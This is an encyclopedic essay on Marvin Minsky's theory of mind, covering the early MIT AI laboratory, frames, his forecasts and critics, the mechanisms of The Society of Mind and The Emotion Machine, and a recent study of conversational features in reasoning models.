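# Marvin Minsky's Society of Mind and the MIT View of Thinking Machines

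## Minsky, the MIT laboratory and its early critics

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who helped to found artificial intelligence and spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His best-known idea is that a mind is a large collection of simple processes, none of which can think by itself. He expected people to build machines on the same plan, and those machines to surpass their makers one day. The theory grew out of laboratory work in the 1960s, much of it on tasks that any small child could do but his programs could not. He later set it out in two books for general readers, *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006).

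Minsky's first learning machine was a neural network, a set of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, which learns by changing the connections between them. He and Dean Edmonds, a fellow graduate student at Princeton, built it in 1951 and called it SNARC. Around 1990 Minsky told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the machine learned quickly at first, then more slowly as it filled up, until it had to forget an old distinction to make a new one. He concluded that it lacked the organisation to learn anything hard, though he also said it was a rather small machine.

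In 1956 Minsky, John McCarthy, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester organised the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually considered the start of artificial intelligence as a field. In their proposal, they listed problems such as making machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and promised "a significant advance" on at least one of them if a well-chosen group worked on it for a summer. According to *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the workshop produced no such advance, though it did establish the new field's main concerns.

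Minsky joined the MIT faculty in 1958, and within about a year he and McCarthy had started an artificial intelligence group there. Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, dates the laboratory to 1970, when the group left MIT's larger computing project to become a separate laboratory. By then McCarthy had gone to Stanford, and Minsky's closest partner was Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked in Geneva with the child psychologist Jean Piaget.

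The group learned from its early programs that calculus was easier to automate than understanding ordinary English. Around 1960 James Slagle, a doctoral student, wrote a program for symbolic integration, a large part of first-year calculus. Some of its hundred or so rules suggested moves in calculus or algebra, and about a dozen, which Minsky called "rules of fear", made the program drop a line of attack when the expressions got too complicated. Minsky recalled that it earned an A on that part of the MIT exam. Daniel Bobrow then tried high-school algebra problems stated in English. The mathematics was far easier, but he had trouble because ordinary words have too many meanings. In Minsky's telling, researchers spent twenty years from the middle 1950s working backwards from the abilities of a college student towards those of an infant, and found each step very hard.

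### The robot that copied blocks

In the 1960s Minsky and Papert set out to build a robot that could look at a structure of children's blocks and copy it. The hardware was crude. Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, described an arm that moved in three axes and an eye with 1,000 by 1,000 light-sensitive points. The eye exposed each point until the current reached a set level, and the computer worked out the brightness from how long this took. Dark spots took longest, so Minsky was waiting for a new eye with a cutoff, "so it won't spend a lot of time looking at a hole".

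Software gave them more trouble. A block's outline changes when the block turns, shadows fall across it, the picture goes out of focus, and the edge between two equally bright faces disappears. One summer Minsky put a freshman, Gerald Sussman, in charge of the vision work, reasoning that everyone else must be on the wrong track, and Sussman did no worse than the others.

Minsky eventually noticed a pattern in the failures. One person's program would find three blocks out of ten and another's would find five, but they were different blocks, so he learned very little from a single score for each program. He and Papert stopped looking for the best program and decided to take ten pretty good ones and write managers to choose among them according to the circumstances. The robot could also rarely make out a shape by vision alone and had to use information about which objects were likely to be there,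 according to a recollection of Minsky's that his student Push Singh quotes in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), which is also the best short history of the theory. Minsky said that he learned more about societies of mind from the hundreds of little programs behind the robot, with names like Move, See and Grasp, than he had from psychology.

The evidence shows only that the vision methods of the 1960s failed in different cases, so combining them would help. Their broader conclusion, that no single method could ever suffice, was speculation about methods nobody had tried yet.

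### Frames

A program with many kinds of knowledge has to find the right piece quickly. In a 1974 memo, "A Framework for Representing Knowledge", Minsky proposed storing knowledge in larger and more structured chunks, which he called frames. A frame describes a typical thing or situation and has slots to fill, with default values for the empty ones.

One of Minsky's examples was a child's birthday party. The top of the frame holds what is always true, in this case that a child has a birthday and guests come. Lower down are slots for the host, the present, the food and the games. A slot can have a condition on what may fill it, and it normally starts with a default, a guess that stands until something contradicts it. Suppose a story begins with Ben inviting Ana to his party and Ana emptying her money box onto the bed. The story hasn't mentioned a present, but a reader with a party frame understands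 at once why she is doing this, because the frame has a slot for a present, a condition that the host should like it, and a default that the guest buys it. If it turns out that Ana has already knitted Ben a scarf, the reader drops that default and keeps the rest of the frame.

Singh sees frames with attached procedures as the precursor of Minsky's later "agents", the parts of a mind that are simple enough to need no thought of their own.

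Minsky also disagreed with McCarthy about how to handle defaults. McCarthy wanted machines to reason in formal logic. In ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, though in everyday thinking it constantly does, as in the scarf example. McCarthy knew this and spent decades developing logics that could tolerate exceptions. Minsky thought that frames and analogy avoided most of the difficulty. He acknowledged that McCarthy's approach had an advantage, telling WGBH that a good theorem lasts a lifetime, while you never know the status of a practical theory from one year to the next.

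### Neat and scruffy

AI researchers came to call these two temperaments neat and scruffy. Neat researchers look for one clean principle, ideally one they can prove things about. Scruffy researchers expect a mind to be an assortment of different devices that evolution happened to leave behind, and they are willing to build it that way. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Minsky complained that AI had taken physics as its model when it should have taken biology. He argued that robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but could not help with housework because a home doesn't restrict what can happen the way a factory does. Even similarity depends on one's purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike for sitting in but quite different for carrying upstairs if one is much heavier.

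Allen Newell, who with Herbert Simon wrote some of the first reasoning programs, had taken the opposite view in 1962. He wanted the problem solver to be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net", which keeps one context and takes it along wherever it goes. A goal net is a web of goals and subgoals, where a subgoal is pursued only because it helps to reach another goal. With this design, whatever the problem solver learns in one place is available in the next. But Minsky and Papert found that in seeing, grasping or talking, a single problem solver was overwhelmed by subgoals. The specialists in Minsky's plan, however, would somehow have to share what they know, and he admitted that hardly anyone was working on the managers the plan required.

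All this rested on a conviction, which the neats mostly shared, that thinking is machinery. Minsky liked to compare AI with the biology of Pasteur's century, when people still believed that living things could not be mere chemistry. He said that anyone who claimed people had something no machine could have was making a religious argument.

The distaste for universal mechanisms also explains the laboratory's most disputed book, *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Minsky and Papert proved strict limits on one-layer neural networks. A small one can tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Research money for networks dried up soon afterwards. Papert defended the book in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of the American Academy's journal *Daedalus*, though he conceded that there had been "some hostility" behind it. He wrote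 that he and Minsky had asked what networks are good for, but researchers who wanted one universal mechanism took them to mean that networks were good for nothing. He also criticized the new multilayer networks. One of them had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn whether two binary digits differ, and he and Minsky suspected that such methods would fail at realistic sizes. They were wrong about that, since the language models of the 2020s are very large multilayer networks.

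### The forecasts

In 1961 Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he wrote on the second page of his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that he was convinced "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI predictions written for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes both statements in context. Some people were skeptical at the time. When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

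The most quoted forecast is much bolder and much less certain. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quotes Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later it would be a genius.

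Minsky denied saying what Darrach quoted in *Life*. Muehlhauser cites two historians of the field who report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, though Muehlhauser could not find it. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article contains other errors. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described watching the machine hurry from room to room, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky later remembered having shared McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record of his endorsing it is from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to hold against Minsky, but he did write the 1967 sentence, which was wrong.

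A generation from 1967 ended in the 1990s. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, quotes Minsky telling an interviewer in that decade that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Programs that could discuss Shakespeare, tell a joke and talk about almost any other subject reached the public in the early 2020s, more than fifty years after both the textbook and the magazine. Whether they amount to general human intelligence is still in dispute, but even if they do, they took about twice as long as Minsky allowed. He died in January 2016, so his more cautious forecast of 1961 also failed, perhaps by less than a decade.

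### Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Brooks

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the mid-1960s and thought the laboratory was repeating an old philosophical mistake. He and his brother Stuart gave a mature version of the case in Daedalus. They argued that a symbolic program needs the everyday world divided into elements that mean the same thing in every context, with rules for combining them. But people pick out elements for some purpose, and without that purpose there is no way to tell which ones matter. A carpenter uses a hammer by skill rather than by consulting a list of its properties, and the skill makes sense only among nails, boards, jobs and customers. If someone writes part of the skill down as facts and rules, applying them takes more common sense, which someone must then write down too. A child who has poured and splashed water for years may know a vast number of typical cases and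 have no underlying theory of liquids for a programmer to extract.

The history of philosophy also supported the brothers' argument. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl had described something much like a frame, with a fixed core and a margin of expected extras. He spent twenty-five years trying to fill in the details for ordinary objects and eventually called the task infinite.

The laboratory first replied to Dreyfus with a 1968 memo by Papert, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, and with a chess program that beat him at a game, though the win had little bearing on his argument about hammers. Minsky's better answer was that writing down common sense is a large but finite job. He estimated that people share about ten million items of it, though the Dreyfuses remembered him hoping for a few hundred thousand, and he blamed the slow progress on colleagues who insisted on a single way of representing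 it. Muehlhauser, who read Dreyfus's first report of 1965 for his study, judged its criticisms of the methods of the day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by those methods. The slip matters because an argument against writing common sense down doesn't rule out a machine acquiring it in some other way.

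Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was willing to grant that machines could have almost any ability. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating users' own phrases back to them. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that whether computers can do a task is a separate question from whether people should give it to them. In his view, judges and therapists owe the people they serve respect and understanding from someone who has lived a human life, and a machine cannot meet that obligation by producing better output. He also feared that nobody would take responsibility for the decisions of large systems that nobody understood.

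Minsky's charge of religion does not answer this argument, which does not assume that the brain contains anything nonphysical. McCarthy came closer to answering it. He distinguished programs that give advice from programs with the power to act, and held that nobody should give a poorly understood program power over anything where it could cause a disaster. This addresses the danger but not Weizenbaum's objection to a machine judge, since he thought that even a perfectly safe and well-understood machine should not do the job.

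Rodney Brooks criticised the laboratory's approach from within. He joined in the 1980s from Stanford, where he had seen a robot cart that was very slow because it stopped to build a model of the room, planned with the model, and only then moved. Brooks's robots had no central model of the scene because they could always look again; he wrote that the world is its own best model. Instead, they had layers of simple behaviour, each running directly from sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards places worth exploring. A higher layer could override a lower one when necessary. One of his machines collected empty drink cans from people's offices, and another walked over rough ground on six legs. Brooks pointed out that most of evolutionary time had gone into developing abilities like these, and very little into abilities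 like chess.

Minsky used the same fact about evolution to explain why things young children do are hard to program, but he drew a different lesson from it. When WGBH asked him where research should begin, he said, without naming Brooks, that anyone who starts with the early stages of evolution will "spend a long time discovering the obvious". He preferred to start from something like a child's grasp of language and work in both directions. He thought a body was convenient for learning but not essential, because a machine given the same knowledge directly would understand just as well. The brain, he said, sits in the dark, connected to the world by "video cables of a sort". Brooks's robots did get around a cluttered room better than the model-builders' robots, but they gave much less reason to think that more layers of the same kind would ever plan a journey or follow a story, which require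 reasoning about things that are not in view. Yet the two men's views were closer than they sounded, since both built behaviour out of many small processes with no central controller. They disagreed mainly about whether those processes need descriptions of the world, since Brooks wanted as few as possible while Minsky wanted a dozen kinds.

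## The Society of Mind: how mindless parts could make a mind

The laboratory's trouble with blocks gave Minsky one reason to build a mind out of many small processes. His second reason was that explaining thinking by parts that already think leaves thinking unexplained. This would be true even if a single vision program had worked perfectly. If a woman recognises her brother because something in her head looks at a picture of him, someone must still explain how that something sees. Psychologists call this inner observer a homunculus, or tiny person, and in the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky calls the idea "unproductive and paradoxical". The book starts from parts that have no thoughts or feelings of their own because with anything cleverer, Minsky wrote, "we'll only have gone around in a circle".

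Minsky found it hard to keep the parts mindless. He and Papert began the book together in the 1970s, and in their unpublished 1976 draft, which Singh quotes, they ask the reader to imagine "sub-persons" holding conversations inside the head. They deny that any of these has significant intelligence, but a sub-person who can hold a conversation does not sound mindless. They dropped the draft because the ideas were not ready. Papert turned to education, and Minsky carried on alone. Even in 1986 he introduced the agents in a child's head as "a host of smaller minds", four pages after promising that each part would be mindless.

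### Builder

Minsky defined an agent as any part of a mind simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as a group of parts seen from outside, as a unit that gets something done. He assumed that each agent is either fully on or fully off, so the state of a mind at any moment is the list of agents that are on. One of Minsky's agents might only open a hand, so it has little in common with today's AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, such as booking a flight, usually under a language model's control. Singh warns that the word "society" can similarly mislead, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialists.

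The book's main example is a child stacking blocks, a task Minsky knew well from the robot. An agent called Builder turns on three others: one that chooses a place for the tower, one called Add that puts on a block, and one that decides whether the tower is high enough. Add in turn calls Find, Get and Put. Find relies on See, Get on Move and Grasp, and Put on Move and Release. From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers. Minsky wrote in *The World of Blocks* that anyone who looked inside would see "nothing more than a few switches" that turn each other on and off. The knowledge belongs to the whole agency, meaning Builder together with the agents under it, rather than to the Builder agent alone.

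A system of switches can also have a goal, in a limited sense. Minsky's "difference-engine", an idea he borrowed from Newell and Simon, is an agency that holds a description of a desired state, compares it with the present state and turns on whatever tends to reduce the difference. If a tower is two blocks shorter than the one described, that difference is enough to turn on Add, and no part of the system has to want a tower.

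But the example gets harder with real blocks, because Find must not choose a block that is holding up the top of the tower. To avoid that, it has to interpret the scene in terms of what Builder is doing. Minsky admitted that Find would have to "understand" the scene (the quotation marks are his) and that this called for further theories. Splitting Add into Find, Get and Put explains something only if Find can be split further until none of the pieces has to understand anything, and nothing in the diagram guarantees that this is possible.

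### K-lines, polynemes and paranomes

If a mind is a set of agents switching on and off, then a memory can be a record of which ones were on. Minsky called such a record a K-line, short for "knowledge-line". When someone solves a problem or has a memorable experience, a K-line attaches to the agents active at the time. Turning it on later reactivates the same agents and puts the person into a state of mind much like the earlier one.

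In *K-Lines*, the section of the book on this theory, Minsky credits his student Kenneth Haase with a good analogy for it. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will end up with red marks, and next time you can take out all the red tools before you start. If you use another colour for another kind of job, some tools will carry several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines. One flaw is that a wrench you tried and found too small will also be red, and Minsky said that real K-lines would need a cleverer policy about what to mark. Singh, however, counts it an advantage that a K-line can preserve false starts and surprises along with the solution, since these are lessons too.

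Recalling an old state of mind can interfere with the present one. *Re-membering*, the next section of the book, considers three policies for a conflict between the agents a memory reactivates and those already at work: favor the remembered agents, favor the current ones, or suppress both. Minsky wanted memories to supply hints without wiping out what a person was in the middle of doing.

A polyneme is a kind of K-line that reaches into several agencies and has a different effect in each. Recognising an apple activates the apple polyneme, which sets the colour agency to red or green, the shape agency to something round and the taste agency to something sweet and a little sour. Other agencies supply the price of apples and the places where people find them. No single agency holds the meaning of "apple", and none needs information about what the others are doing. The connections come from experience,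 so a person who has only encountered apples in pies will have a rather different polyneme.

Paranomes keep several descriptions of the same thing consistent. Suppose one agency records that a cup is to your left and another records that it is beside the window. If somebody moves the cup to the door, both records should change. A paranome links the location slot in each, so updating one updates the other to match. If one description doesn't help with a problem, the mind can switch to another that already contains the same facts.

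### What happens when agents conflict

Minsky's rule for conflict was the principle of non-compromise. The *Glossary of Terms*, a selection from the book on an MIT website, states that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If a child cannot decide whether to add a block or knock the tower down, the agent in charge of playing weakens, and soon the child notices that she is hungry and leaves.

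*Papert's Principle* (1988), an excerpt from the paperback edition, applies the rule to a child judging which of two jars has more water. The agent Tall counts in favour of "more" and the agent Thin in favour of "less". Minsky put an administrator, Appearance, above them. It passes on either answer, but gives none when a jar is both taller and thinner. Another agency can then decide, such as one that has tracked whether anybody added water. Papert's principle is the more general idea that children often advance by acquiring new managers for skills they already have, rather than new skills.

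Minsky thought that averaging the two answers was a trap, and he explained why in his *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, which had funded the work for years. He imagined a gene whose product comes to do one job in the heart and another in the brain. The animal gains at first, but after that almost any change that improves the heart will harm the brain, and evolution gets stuck with a compromise between the two. Copying the gene solves the problem by letting each copy specialise. He thought that minds that compromise between their parts would get stuck in the same way.

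The rule does break deadlocks, but it doesn't ensure that the agency that takes over will make a better decision, since an agency such as hunger doesn't take the tower into account.

### Communication without a shared language

Such simple agents can hardly send one another messages. An agent that only opens a hand has no way to represent "red" or "behind the box". Minsky observed that small languages are harder to translate between than large ones, because they contain too few meanings to match up. He concluded that agencies mostly "exploit" each other, by which he meant that one agency uses another's effects without understanding how they are produced, much as a driver uses a steering wheel.

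K-lines make this possible. The sender only has to turn on a K-line shaped by past successes, and it arouses the right agents at the other end in their own terms. Paranomes need no message, because each agency's own description is already up to date. For complicated ideas, Minsky proposed something closer to speech. One agency rebuilds the idea step by step and sends a signal for each step, and the other follows the signals to build its own version. This requires some agreement about what the signals mean. Minsky expected misunderstandings and thought a mind had to tolerate them.

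A brain has no room to wire every agent to every other. In *Connections*, Minsky pointed out that a telephone system doesn't need to connect every pair of phones directly, because calls go through exchanges. In *Connection Lines*, he described a scheme that needs less wiring, which Calvin Mooers had invented in 1946. All the agents share one bundle of wires. Each sender excites a few of them, chosen at random, and each receiver responds to only one combination. If each sender excites five of ten wires, there are 252 possible combinations.

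The number of possible combinations grows quickly with more wires. To take an example that is not in the book, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose 10 wires out of 100. Two random choices share one wire on average, since each wire in the first has a one in ten chance of being in the second. Fewer than one pair in a thousand shares five or more wires, so a receiver will seldom mistake one sender for another.

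When so many agents signal at once that most of the wires are live, they can set off the wrong receivers. Minsky proposed adding more wires. He estimated that with ten thousand wires, and about fifty used by each agent, a hundred agents could signal together with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off a particular wrong receiver. That estimate is very cautious, because a hundred such signals leave only about 39 per cent of the wires live, and the chance that all fifty of another receiver's wires are among them is nearer one in 10^20.

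Yet Minsky thought purely random wiring was "a bad idea" for a mind. He argued in *Distributed Memory* that if no wire means anything by itself, one agency will have great difficulty learning to exploit another. He guessed that small groups of lines in the brain would turn out to have local meanings.

### The reviews of 1991 and the missing program

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book, followed by Minsky's *Society of Mind: A Response to Four Reviews*. Michael Dyer's review discussed a difficulty with frames. A network that switches on "Ana", "Ben" and "scarf" has not recorded who gave the scarf to whom. In the book, Minsky addressed this with agents called pronomes, each of which controls a short-term memory for one role, such as the giver. Singh reports that Dyer described several other ways to build frames from simple connected units, including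 one of his own.

Minsky used his response partly to defend his vocabulary. He explained that he had reused "agent" and "agency" because English has no standard way to distinguish between a process seen from outside and the machinery that produces it. He also worked out the step-by-step signalling scheme for complicated ideas in that response. Five years after the book, he was still supplying mechanisms and Dyer was offering alternatives to some of those already in it, so an engineer who wanted to build a society of mind in 1991 would have had to make many of the decisions herself.

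Singh reported in 2003 that hardly anyone had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory, though he thought it would one day be proved right. Robert Hearn had used polynemes, pronomes and several kinds of frame to control a simulated robot, and Pattie Maes had written a planning system on similar lines. Another group had borrowed an idea from K-lines, replaying the whole search that led to an old solution, including the dead ends, but nobody had built a literal K-line. Existing programs that let several specialists work on a common "blackboard" became difficult to control, and Singh doubted that the design could work for thousands of agents, most of which could not read what the others had written.

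Newell's rival theory, Soar, did much better in this respect. Newell wanted to explain all of thinking with a small set of mechanisms, which is the opposite of Minsky's approach, but the two theories have features in common. When Soar gets stuck, it opens a new space of possibilities to search, much as Minsky's managers bring in new agents after a conflict. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a "chunk", which resembles a K-line. Minsky listed these similarities in his review of Newell's book.

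The most important difference is that Newell's group kept writing versions of Soar that ran. Singh blamed the lack of a running society on the book's fragmentary style, which scatters the mechanisms through the text, and on the field's split into specialities. Both explanations are fair, but researchers can learn where they were wrong when a running program fails, and after seventeen years nobody had been able to do that with Minsky's theory.

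### Voices in a language model

Researchers have since looked for societies of mind in machines that were not designed as such. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They argue that this training succeeds partly because the working comes to resemble a conversation between different points of view, and they name Minsky among the forerunners of the idea.

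Researchers gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four were ordinary models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read their written reasoning and counted signs of conversation. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its relative's to pose a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly objected to its own steps, while its relative reached a wrong answer without raising objections.

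A count like this can't show whether the conversation helps the model reason, so Kim and colleagues intervened in the model directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" They then tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent when they strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8 per cent when they steered it in the opposite direction.

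They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only right answers and correct format. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicting views became more common even though they weren't rewarded. In another run, they first showed the model worked solutions, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue version had reached 38 per cent and the monologue version 28. A model that hadn't been shown any worked solutions eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up learning. With a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap between the dialogue and monologue versions was wider, at 40 per cent against 18 after 150 steps.

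The steering result is the most impressive of these and the easiest to overinterpret. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about four points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Most of the doubling therefore comes from surprise in particular, and a person working alone who mutters "wait" and checks her sum gets much the same benefit. The strengthened model did check its results far more often. In Kim and colleagues' own statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for the smaller part of the gain, but that analysis relies on the judge's counts.

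Relying on the judge also weakens the evidence for the "voices". Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true numbers. But success at counting real speakers is poor evidence that DeepSeek-R1's working contains five, because one network wrote all of it.

Even if the voices are real, they are far too clever to be agents in Minsky's sense. In the chemistry problem the judge found five, including a sceptical checker and a specialist in recalling similar reactions. Explaining a model's reasoning by a checker that can itself reason is circular, which Minsky wanted to avoid. These characters look more like the sub-persons of the 1976 draft. A team of separate AI agents may be useful, but it has the same defect as a model of a mind, because every member is a complete language model. Such a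 team also uses more computation than one AI agent working alone, so a fair comparison would have to give the single AI agent the same amount.

The features are better candidates. Kim and colleagues examined a layer with 32,768 of them, and the one for surprise was active on fewer than about two words in ten thousand. Strengthening it activated over 300 additional features related to personality and nearly 400 related to expertise. A feature that activates hundreds of others is much like a K-line, though nobody has shown that this one reactivates a set of features that had worked together before.

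### One learning method

The way these models were built is a bigger problem for Minsky than anything inside them. Patrick Winston, introducing Minsky's essay on neat and scruffy AI, summed up its advice as building systems "out of diverse components", each with its own justification. The builders of language models did nearly the reverse. They trained one kind of network on an enormous amount of text, using one general method to adjust its connections, and later added rewards for correct answers. They didn't design separate agencies for grammar or chemistry, and so far their approach has worked better than the one Minsky recommended to engineers.

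Minsky and Papert had doubted that networks would work at realistic sizes, and in the 1988 report Minsky gave a reason. He expected that if a single, highly connected network learned several different kinds of task, they would interfere with each other, and more so as the network grew. Such networks, he wrote, are good at connecting things and "not so good at keeping them separate". He added that enthusiasts would disagree and that only the future could tell. The evidence since then has gone against him, because language models handle translation, programming and mathematics in one network and have generally become better at all of them with size. He was right that these networks would be opaque, because you can't tell from a sum of many numbers what went into it, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders to deal with that problem. But he was wrong to conclude that opaque systems would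 tend to become unable to reason.

Minsky's defenders can reply that the network does have this diversity because it learned it. The reply has merit because Minsky's theory allowed for learned diversity. The same report describes the theory as based on large numbers of simple agents that "all use similar processes", with most of the knowledge in the connections between them. Minsky expected big systems to form clumps of specialists as they learned. Singh's account of the theory, in which every agent may use a different kind of process, fits language models much less well.

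This reply risks being too easy, since any large network has many parts that do different things. Minsky conjectured more specifically that the clumps would have few connections between them and would use internal languages that the others could not read. Language models don't obviously look like that. Each layer adds its output to a common set of numbers, the residual stream, which all later layers can read. This is closer to Mooers's shared bundle of wires. A direct test would be to damage one clump at a time. If arithmetic disappears and grammar survives, and the same holds for other pairs of abilities, Minsky was right about how a mind is organised, though wrong about how to build one. If damage anywhere makes everything slightly worse, "society" is only another word for a big network. The steering experiment cannot decide between the two, because a feature that affects hundreds of others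 would be expected in either case.

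## The Emotion Machine: emotion, understanding and consciousness

A society of specialists with nobody in charge still needs a way to detect when it is going wrong. Minsky looked for supervisors that could help with this while knowing very little, because a supervisor that understood what all the specialists were doing would have brought back the homunculus.

### Knowing what not to do

*The Society of Mind* describes two kinds of agent that only prevent things, suppressors and censors. In the section *Suppressors*, Minsky described an agent that waits until a person has a bad idea and then blocks the action. If a cook reaches for a pan just out of the oven, a suppressor stops her hand, and she has to think of something else. This is safe but slow, because she has already spent time on a useless idea. A censor acts earlier, on the states of mind that usually come before the bad idea, so she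 picks up a cloth without considering the bare handle.

Censors save time but need a lot of memory. Many states of mind can lead to the same bad idea, and Minsky pointed out in *Censors* that the earlier a censor acts, the more of them it has to recognise. If ten different states can lead to each state, a censor working three steps ahead has to recognise a thousand. He guessed that each person might accumulate millions of censor memories. Singh reports that Minsky also suggested that such negative knowledge could be most of what people know, and that laughing at a joke may be a way of learning about a mistake in reasoning. The amount of negative knowledge would be hard to check, because nobody can observe the thoughts a person doesn't have. A cook who never thinks of touching the handle may have an effective censor, or may just be in the habit of picking up the cloth.

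Some mistakes have little to do with the subject a person is thinking about. Minsky proposed a way to catch these in *B-Brains*. One part of the mind, the A-brain, deals with the outside world, while another, the B-brain, deals only with the A-brain. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it do something else. If A is lost in detail, B makes it take a broader view, and if A is too vague, B makes it focus on detail. B can detect that a child has tried the same jigsaw piece in the same gap four times without any knowledge of jigsaws. So for loops, at least, the B-brain is not another homunculus, though recognising that A is "confused" is a much harder job for a mindless part.

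Minsky expected people to acquire many of their supervisors by learning, in the way Papert's principle describes for the child with the two jars.

### Critics, selectors and anger

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky combined these devices in one scheme. A critic recognises a kind of problem or mistake, and a selector then turns on suitable mental resources. "Resource" was his later, looser word for almost any part or process of a mind. Censors and suppressors became kinds of critic. *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, from a draft of the book, adds the corrector, which warns only when a dangerous action is already under way, such as a hand moving towards a flame. Selectors developed from K-lines, according to Singh, but a selector sets up a whole way of thinking, with its own goals, memories and strategies.

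Minsky thought that emotions were ways of thinking in this sense, and anger was one of his examples. Suppose a neighbour keeps parking across a man's gate, and three polite notes have not helped. A critic recognises an obstacle that patience has not removed. A selector turns on resources for fast and forceful action, and turns off some that normally restrain him, such as caution and the ability to imagine the neighbour's point of view. He goes next door and shouts. His anger consists of which resources are on and which are off, and is not something added to his thinking. This explains rather well why an angry man can be quicker and more determined than usual but also more stupid. If shouting fails too, another critic can turn caution back on.

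In 2007, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham who had developed a similar theory, called the book a major achievement but complained that it stretched the word "emotion" to cover too many control functions. If any switch of resources counts as an emotion, then planning a train journey is one, and the word no longer identifies what anger and grief have in common. Sloman had used the layers of his own design to separate emotions from moods, attitudes and pleasures. He added that the label mattered less than Minsky's insights, which is fair, since critics and selectors would work equally well under another name. But describing both fear and concentration as selections of resources does not explain how they differ.

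### Six levels without a ruler

Critics can respond to events in the outside world or in the mind, and Minsky accordingly arranged mental activity in six levels. *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of the book, illustrates the levels with the example of Joan, who is crossing a road on her way to deliver a report.

| Level | What Joan does |
|---|---|
| Instinctive reactions | Hears a sound and turns her head |
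| Learned reactions | Recognises an oncoming car as a danger |
| Deliberative thinking | Compares crossing with going back, and sprints across |
| Reflective thinking | Reconsiders how she made the decision |
| Self-reflective thinking | Remembers her injured knee and judges that she was reckless |
| Self-conscious reflection | Wonders what her friends would have thought of her |

At the deliberative level, Joan uses rules with three parts: a situation, an action and a likely result. For example, if she is in the street and crosses, she may be injured. She can look several steps ahead by linking such rules, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. With two choices at each of twenty steps, there are 2^20 paths, about a million. Minsky suggested searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Each search then has 2^10 paths, for a total of 2,048,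 about 500 times fewer. This assumes that the backward search also has two branches at each step, which is not always true. A good guess about a halfway point reduces the search further, and Minsky thought people make such guesses from common sense, mostly by analogy with problems they have already solved.

Minsky also used Joan to criticise the idea that people learn mainly through reward. She cannot have learned by trial and error that cars are dangerous, because that would probably have killed her. Either somebody told her or she worked it out.

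The higher levels become active when the lower ones fail. Joan normally walks without thinking about it and plans her steps only when her knee gives her trouble. Minsky saw nothing mysterious in a brain that reflects on itself, because most parts of a brain already respond to other parts rather than to the outside world.

An imaginary psychologist in the chapter objects that the levels overlap. Minsky agrees and compares them to the seven seas, whose borders nobody can draw exactly. The number six isn't firm either. Singh's doctoral thesis of the same year, which Minsky supervised, also has six levels, but it combines instinctive and learned reactions at the bottom and adds a level for ideals at the top. It is safer to treat the levels as a way of sorting examples than as a finding about the brain.

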